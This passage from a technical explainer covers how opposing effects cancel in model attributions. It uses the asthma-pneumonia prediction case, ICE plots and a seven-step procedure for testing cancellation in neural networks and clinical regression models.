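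The first figure is the squared total effect, 0.05², times exercise's variance of 1. The second is the squared direct effect, 0.50², times the 43% of exercise's variance that the controls don't predict. If we treat food and activity as one block and average over the two orders, exercise gets a share of 19%, which measures neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

Saarela and Karvanen's example concerns differences in hospital care between social groups. If group membership comes first, its component includes any difference in care that arises because group membership affects health. If clinical condition comes first, the group component covers only differences between equally ill patients. A health service that wants to know whether it treats similar patients alike therefore needs to put clinical condition first. When several variables play parallel roles and no order makes more sense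 than another, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to give the whole block one number.

Even in a sensible order, a component has a causal interpretation only if the variables that precede it adequately control for confounding. The researcher has to check this for each component against a diagram of the causes, including unmeasured ones.

### Asthma and pneumonia

An offsetting path can also be strong enough to reverse a predictor's sign. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known clinical case. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system, which learned simple rules, associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death.

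Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led to better treatment, which more than offset the extra danger. The prediction of lower risk was accurate for patients who received that care. If a hospital had used it to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that made the prediction accurate.

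Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the asthma coefficient.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so an expert can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and showed the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

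The study shows that several kinds of model learned the asthma pattern. It doesn't measure how much of the pattern is due to treatment, because none of the 46 features records the care a patient received. In a later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors say only that most of the asthma patients were "probably" admitted to hospital immediately, and "possibly" to intensive care. They add that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause and call for further investigation.

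They propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is safer than leaving it in, but still gives asthma no effect on the predicted risk. Redrawing it requires a number that these data can't supply, because hardly anyone knows how the same patients would have fared without the extra care. Removing the feature and retraining could be worse, since correlated features such as wheezing might take over part of the pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn in general terms that removing features changes the curves in this way.

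Adding treatment as a control may not reveal the direct effect either. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so treatment may appear harmful unless the data also include how ill each patient was.

### Average curves that hide opposite effects

In the asthma case, the opposing effects act on the same patient. Opposing effects can also act on different patients and cancel only in the average, as the scores of a head can when it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

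Analysts often describe a feature's effect with a partial dependence plot. They set the feature to one value for every patient, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. Suppose that as a blood marker rises from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 30% in half the patients and falls from 30% to 10% in the other half. If both changes are linear, the average is 20% at every value and the curve is flat. A ranking based on how much the curve varies would put the marker last, although it can change every patient's predicted risk by 20 percentage points.

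*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes drawing a curve for each patient instead of only their average. These individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots would show two sets of lines crossing in the middle. If patients also differ widely in baseline risk, the lines may be hard to tell apart. The paper therefore suggests a centred version, in which all curves start from the same point, and a version that plots the curves' slopes.

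The pneumonia model contains a real example of opposite slopes. Predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but for those with cancer, the interaction term for age and cancer declines with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers, which is plausible but untested. Because the model has a separate term for the interaction, an expert can see the pattern without drawing individual curves.

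ICE plots can show only what the model has learned. If the two halves of the patients differ in a gene that nobody measured, the model can't tell them apart, and every individual curve will be as flat as the average. The plots can also show differences that aren't real, because the model has overfitted or because the analyst has set the marker to a value that would never occur in that patient.

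## A procedure for testing whether cancellation distorts an attribution

An analyst can use seven steps to test whether cancellation has distorted a list of credits, in either a network or a statistical model. Several steps are needed because neither the list itself nor any single calculation can settle the question. The early steps use credits the analyst already has. The later ones need interventions, so they are worth running only on parts that look suspicious.

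The following clinical example uses invented numbers. A high level of a blood marker adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds of death (the logarithm of the odds). Doctors who see a high marker give a treatment, which subtracts 0.7:

log-odds of death = b + 0.8 × marker − 0.7 × treatment

The marker and treatment variables are each 1 or 0, and b is the baseline. The marker's credit is 0.8 if treatment is held fixed and 0.1 if treatment changes in response to the marker. Excluding the baseline, the cancellation ratio for a treated patient with a high marker is (0.8 + 0.7) / 0.1 = 15. If the patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, a high marker raises it to about 20% without treatment and about 11% with treatment.

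| Step | In a network | In a statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Choose the direct or the total effect | Choose the direct effect, the total effect or association with the target |
| 2. Compute the cancellation ratio | Use the components' DLA scores on each prompt | Use the terms that add up to each case's prediction |
| 3. Look for opposed pairs | Correlate components' scores across prompts | Correlate terms' contributions across cases |
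| 4. Cut the suspected link | Remove the earlier output from the later component's input only | Change the cause while the responding variable stays fixed |
| 5. Replace the input | Run the component on unrelated text | Give the term another case's value |
| 6. Score the pair jointly | Remove both components together | Change both variables together |
| 7. Test the method | Plant a cancelling pair, then try random components | Simulate a cancelling pair, then shuffle the data |

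### Step 1: State the question

A doctor who wants to know how dangerous a high marker is without treatment needs the 0.8, while a hospital forecasting deaths under its current practice needs the 0.1. Both numbers are correct, so the analyst has to decide which one the conclusion requires before looking for an error.

Association with the target is a separate question, for which the covariance correction is a better starting point than either effect.

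If the analyst can measure both the total and the direct effect, cancellation appears as a total effect that is smaller than the direct effect or has the opposite sign. A difference alone doesn't show cancellation, because effects that reinforce each other also produce one. For example, if the treatment were harmful and added 0.7, the direct effect would still be 0.8 but the total would be 1.5.

### Step 2: Compute the cancellation ratio

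The ratio should be computed only from attribution scores that add up to the output. DLA scores do, but ablation scores don't, so a ratio computed from ablation scores would not describe the output.

A high ratio indicates that large contributions oppose each other somewhere, but it can also just mean that the model is nearly undecided. The analyst should therefore report the absolute total next to the ratio. Contributions of +0.02 and −0.01 have a ratio of 3, but they hardly matter if other components contribute 5.

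A small credit can also be ambiguous, because the component's effects may be weak or may be strong and opposed. Liu and colleagues examined a neuron in one of their digit-recognition networks that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". They divided its contribution among all the paths from the neuron to that score. The positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the neuron's net contribution was large, so the paths were strong and cancelled each other. A ratio computed over neurons alone would have missed most of this cancellation, because the neurons in the next layer mostly had net contributions of the same sign.

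The ratio can also describe one component across many prompts. Kramár and colleagues do this with a measure that runs from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation). A ratio of R here equals 1 − 1/R on their scale, so 15 becomes 0.93. In a clinical model, individual effect curves similarly show effects that run in opposite directions for different patients.

### Step 3: Look for opposed pairs

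The ratio doesn't show which parts oppose each other, so the analyst correlates the parts' credits across prompts or patients. Two parts are a suspected pair if their credits are large, opposite in sign and strongly negatively correlated. The credits for the marker and the treatment would have a correlation of exactly −1 if doctors treated every patient with a high marker and nobody else.

This result can arise in several other ways. For example, two parts may respond to a shared cause and not to each other, as when two features contain the same noise.

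The choice of cases can also create the correlation. Suppose two components are unrelated, but the analyst keeps only prompts on which their sum is close to 1.5. Whenever one component is high on those prompts, the other must be low. A study of intensive care patients has the same problem if it includes only patients whose overall risk falls within a narrow range.

Weights can help separate a real link from a shared cause. Ahmad and colleagues compared what an upstream neuron writes with what each later unit reads, and standardised the match against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Units with a closer match responded more strongly when the researchers changed the upstream neuron, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in four models. But the match doesn't predict the sign of the response, and it covers only the direct route between the neuron and the later unit. A close match is therefore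 a reason to test a pair further, not a substitute for the test.

A missing correlation isn't conclusive either. Oskin compared components in the middle of a network (writers) with the components that read their output (readers). When he scored writers by their effect on output tokens and readers by the inputs of their own layer, the correlation was −0.02. When he scored both by the inputs of the reader's layer, the correlation rose to 0.28 and beat a random control of equal size in 76% of cases. Opposition can also be spread over several components. If six heads each remove a sixth of an output, the analyst may find the opposition only by adding up their scores.

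### Step 4: Cut the suspected link

A correlation between two components' credits doesn't show that one component responds to the other. To test whether the later component responds to the earlier one, the analyst removes the earlier component's output from the later component's input and leaves it in place everywhere else. If the opposing credit disappears, the later component was responding to the earlier one.

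Kramár and colleagues intervene on a single link by recalculating the later component as if the earlier one had changed, while keeping everything between them at its ordinary value. They then run the rest of the network with the new value of the later component and the original value of the earlier one. In the two-head example, cutting the link from A to C changes C's output from −2.7 to 0 while A still writes 3.0, so the logit difference rises from 1.5 to 4.2. Cutting the link from marker to treatment raises the marker's credit from 0.1 to 0.8.

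The later component might also lose its opposing credit because the cut has disrupted it in general. To check for this, the analyst can subtract a random vector of the same length from the component's input. If the credit disappears then too, the result is little evidence about the suspected link. The analyst should also hold the final scaling factor constant, since removing any vector can rescale every score. Ahmad and colleagues found that this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited.

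Their experiments also show how to cut a link by degrees. They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and moved an upstream neuron between its values on the two. They call its position λ, which is +1 at the ordinary value, 0 halfway and −1 at the value from the other statement. A later unit's contribution to the correct verdict then followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

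Here γ is how strongly the unit responds to the upstream neuron, and "own" is what it contributes when that neuron favours neither verdict. A negative γ means the unit opposes the upstream signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those values were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings between them with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence that the units respond steadily rather than switching on only when the signal is lost.

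The slope alone doesn't distinguish erasure from backup, because a backup that takes over gradually would also have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call every unit with a negative slope a counterweight, but some of the units they tested were inert on ordinary runs. An analyst should report the starting contribution along with the slope.

In logistic regression, leaving out a variable can change a marker's coefficient even if nothing offsets the marker. An analyst who tries to measure the link by fitting a clinical model with and without treatment, then comparing the marker's two coefficients, could mistake this change for an offsetting path. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −2, the marker adds 0.8, and an unrelated risk factor that half the patients have adds 3. Leaving out the risk factor lowers the marker's coefficient from 0.8 to about 0.48. Comparing predicted risks for the same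 patients avoids this mistake.

### Step 5: Replace the input

This step tests whether a part's credit depends on the case. The analyst gives the part unrelated input and scores it again on the original question. If the credit remains, the part isn't using this prompt or patient to favour the prediction. If step 4 also found a link, the later part is probably removing something constant, and the earlier part's large credit explains little about this case.

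If the credit drops sharply, the part depends on the case, but cancellation is still possible, so the analyst also needs step 4. Janiak and colleagues ran both tests on the same head.

In a statistical model, the equivalent is to replace one patient's value for a term with another patient's. Suppose each unit of blood pressure adds 0.02 to the log-odds. The blood pressure term then gets a credit of 2.8 for a patient at 140 and 2.6 for a patient at the average of 130. Almost all of the credit remains after the replacement, and the model's baseline offsets it. Subtracting the average patient's credit leaves 0.2, the part specific to the first patient.

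A credit can also remain because the replacement resembles the original, for example in length or language. The analyst should vary these properties before concluding that the output is constant.

### Step 6: Score the pair jointly

The analyst next removes both parts together and compares the result with removing each one alone. If the two parts have large, opposite direct effects but removing both has only a small effect, this confirms that they mostly cancel, as heads A and C do. If removing both does far more damage than removing the earlier part alone, the later part is probably a backup.

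Measuring the interaction between components is practical only for pairs suspected of cancelling. Zhang and Wang note that changing several components at once adds an interaction for each pair, and that the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

The scale of measurement can create an interaction by itself. For the treated patient in the clinical example, changing the marker to normal while keeping the treatment lowers the risk of death by 5.7 percentage points. Withdrawing only the treatment raises it by 8.9 points. These effects sum to an increase of 3.2 points, but making both changes lowers the risk by 0.9 points. On the log-odds scale, the effects of the two changes add exactly (−0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1). The analyst should therefore test for interactions on the scale on which the model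 adds its terms.

A third part can also distort the comparison. In three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, two upstream neurons carried the true-or-false signal. At low doses, changing both neurons together moved the later units by more than the sum of the two separate changes. The researchers attribute the excess to the neuron they did not change in each separate test, which still carried part of the signal. If a pair's joint effect is unexpectedly large, the analyst should look for another source of the same information before concluding that one part is a backup for the other.

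### Step 7: Plant a cancellation and run a random control

The first six steps can give convincing results for the wrong reason, so the analyst should repeat them on cases where the answer is known. In a network, the analyst can add a vector to the residual stream at one layer and subtract 90% of it at a later layer. In a statistical model, the analyst can simulate patients whose risk follows the marker-and-treatment formula. A sound method should recover the 0.8, the −0.7 and the total of 0.1.

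Wilming and colleagues planted suppressor variables in their images and included control images with no signal. On the control images, the classifiers reached about 60% accuracy on training data but only chance accuracy on new data. Every attribution method also performed at chance on these images, as it should without a signal. An attribution map for such a classifier can still look structured, so the control shows how much structure overfitting can produce.

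A random control is especially important for step 3 because the analyst selects pairs from many candidates. If 1,000 components have unrelated scores on 100 prompts, the most negative of their 499,500 correlations will be about −0.4 by chance. To find the chance level for real scores, the analyst can shuffle the order of prompts separately for each component and record the most negative correlation. A suspected pair's correlation should be clearly more negative than that value. Ahmad and colleagues reduced this selection problem by choosing their later units from the weights alone, before they ran any intervention.

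The control for an intervention is to intervene on an equal number of random components, because an effect could come from the amount of disruption rather than from the particular components chosen. Oskin compared his small sufficient sets with eight random components, which never reproduced any of 115 predictions on their own.

A method that misses an obvious planted pair is clearly unsuitable, but one that finds it could still miss weaker or more complicated cases. Planted pairs are often larger and cleaner than natural ones, and a network may not respond to an unfamiliar vector as it does to its own outputs.

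### Bounding the effect of components that a ranking missed

The procedure starts with components that have noticeable credits, so it can miss a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. A reliability score can flag some of these components, but it doesn't bound how large a missed effect could be. Kramár and colleagues get such a bound by patching random subsets of the components.

The analyst first patches the top-ranked components individually (1,024 of them in the paper's example). On each further run, the analyst patches a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p, and records the change in output. Kramár and colleagues set p to 1% or 3%, because higher values consistently did worse. A component's estimated effect is the average change on runs that included it, m₁, minus the average change on runs that left it out, m₀. Every run provides information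 about every remaining component, so the method doesn't need a separate run for each.

The test starts from the assumption that a component's effect is at least θ in size and asks whether the data contradict this:

t = (θ − |m₁ − m₀|) / s

Here s is the standard error of the difference. A large t means that an effect as big as θ is unlikely. The upper bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject for every remaining component. Testing many components doesn't require the usual correction for multiple comparisons, because the bound rises if the test fails to reject θ for even one of them.

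Suppose the analyst makes 10,000 runs with p = 3%, so a typical component is included in 300. The average change is 0.50 on those runs and 0.45 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both groups. The standard error is √(1/300 + 1/9,700), or about 0.059. The 99% confidence bound for this component is 0.05 + 2.34 × 0.059, or about 0.19. If no other component has a higher bound, the analyst can be 99% confident that the ranking missed no single effect larger than 0.19.

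In one of the paper's tests, computing the bound revealed the largest missed component reasonably early. In another, where the ranking had missed no large components, the bound kept falling with more runs. The method takes much less compute per prompt when an analyst studies many prompts, because each run can use a different one.

The bound assumes that the effects of different components are roughly additive. If they interact in pairs, the estimate is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions. For head A in the two-head example, the total effect is 0.3 and its interaction with C is 0.3 − (0.3 − 2.7) = 2.7. With p = 3%, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.03 × 2.7, or about 0.38. This error is tolerable, but it could be much larger for a component that interacts with hundreds of others. The test also assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found this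 reasonable in their data but suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the runs, as a more reliable alternative.

Even an accurate bound covers only the average total effect of one component at a time. A component can fall below the bound if it has a direct effect of 10 but a total effect of 0.1, or if it raises the output on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half. Two heads that back each other up can also both fall below the bound, even though removing them together would change the prediction.

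### Whether the bound carries over to features

The calculation works for input features too. The analyst replaces random subsets of a patient's features with values from other patients, and compares the model's output with and without each replacement. For a model with 50 features, replacing each one separately is simpler. Random subsets are useful when there are thousands of features, such as pixels or genes.

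Patching a network component lets later components respond, so the bound limits the component's total effect. But changing the marker in a patient's record doesn't change the treatment entry, so here the bound limits the marker's direct effect of 0.8 on the model's output and gives no information about its total effect of 0.1.

The bound also doesn't measure a feature's association with the target. A suppressor can have a high bound, and a copy of the best predictor can have a bound near zero if the model doesn't use it. Replacing features independently can create patients who couldn't exist, such as a man with a pregnancy complication, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

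An analyst could instead refit the model without random subsets of features, to bound how much accuracy each feature adds. Redundant features make this misleading. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both may reduce it a lot. If each feature is removed with probability p = 3%, each of the two would get an estimate of only 3% of that joint loss. The bound is still correct for single features, but it is a poor guide to groups when features are correlated. Grouping correlated features before sampling would help.

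### A high ratio depends on the decomposition

Anyone can split a contribution into large opposing parts. A credit of 0.1 is also 1,000.1 − 1,000, which has a ratio of about 20,000. That split is artificial, but a reasonable change of variables can alter the ratio just as easily. In the clinical example, let "untreated" be 1 for patients who have a high marker but no treatment, and 0 for everyone else. If only patients with high markers receive the treatment, the same model is

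log-odds of death = b + 0.1 × marker + 0.7 × untreated

The model, the patients and every prediction are the same as before. For a treated patient, the contributions are now 0.1 and 0, so the ratio is 1 instead of 15 and there is no longer any cancellation.

The original version is more useful for judging the treatment because it gives the treatment its own term, while the rewritten version is more useful for finding patients at risk under current practice. We can't tell from the ratio which version is correct, so a high value is a reason to continue with the later steps, not proof of an error.

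A network can also be divided into parts in more than one way. Kramár and colleagues treat single neurons as the parts but acknowledge growing evidence that meaningful units are often directions that combine many neurons. An analyst who switches from neurons to directions will generally get a different ratio. Reporting the ratio at two levels of detail would show how much it depends on how the network is divided.

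Cancellation can also be how a system works. Liu and colleagues explain that the retina picks out edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever an image is uniform. The large opposing signals in a uniform area are part of the explanation, so an attribution that gave only their near-zero sum would be accurate but would leave out the mechanism.

### Cutting a link in observational data

Step 4 is much easier in a network than in a hospital. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with a link intact and once with it cut. The experimenter can also inspect everything that feeds into a component, and no unrecorded cause can affect the result. The main risk is pushing the network into a state it would never reach naturally. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line response flattened once they pushed the upstream neuron past its value on the opposite statement,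 so they make no claim about values beyond that point.

Because a patient can't both receive and not receive the treatment, an analyst with hospital records has to compare different patients, and the untreated ones may differ in ways the records don't show. Suppose doctors treat nearly everyone with a high marker. The few left untreated could be as ill as the others, frailer (if doctors thought they couldn't tolerate the treatment) or healthier (if they seemed not to need it). For the table, we assume that these differences are unrecorded and shift the untreated patients' log-odds by 0.5. The true effects are 0.8 and −0.7 in every row.

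| Untreated patients | Marker's estimated direct effect | Treatment's estimated effect | Total | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ill as treated patients | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Frailer | 1.3 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Healthier | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |

The total is the same in each row, but the apparent cancellation varies fivefold. If the untreated patients were healthier by 0.7, the cancellation would disappear. Gelbach's decomposition would divide the difference between the total and direct effects with correct arithmetic, but it would use the same biased coefficients. And if doctors treated every patient with a high marker, we couldn't separate the two effects using the data.

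The fitted clinical model is a known computation, so an analyst can change the treatment entry and see exactly how the prediction responds. When the untreated patients are frailer than the treated ones, changing the entry from treated to untreated would raise the predicted log-odds by 1.2. This correctly describes the model, but withdrawing the treatment from a real patient would raise the log-odds by only 0.7.

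To estimate the effect in patients, the analyst needs untreated patients who are comparable to the treated ones. A trial that assigned the treatment at random would provide them, but withholding a treatment that doctors believe works would often be unethical. A temporary shortage of the drug could also provide them if it affected patients regardless of how ill they were. If doctors saved the remaining doses for the sickest patients, the comparison would be biased again.
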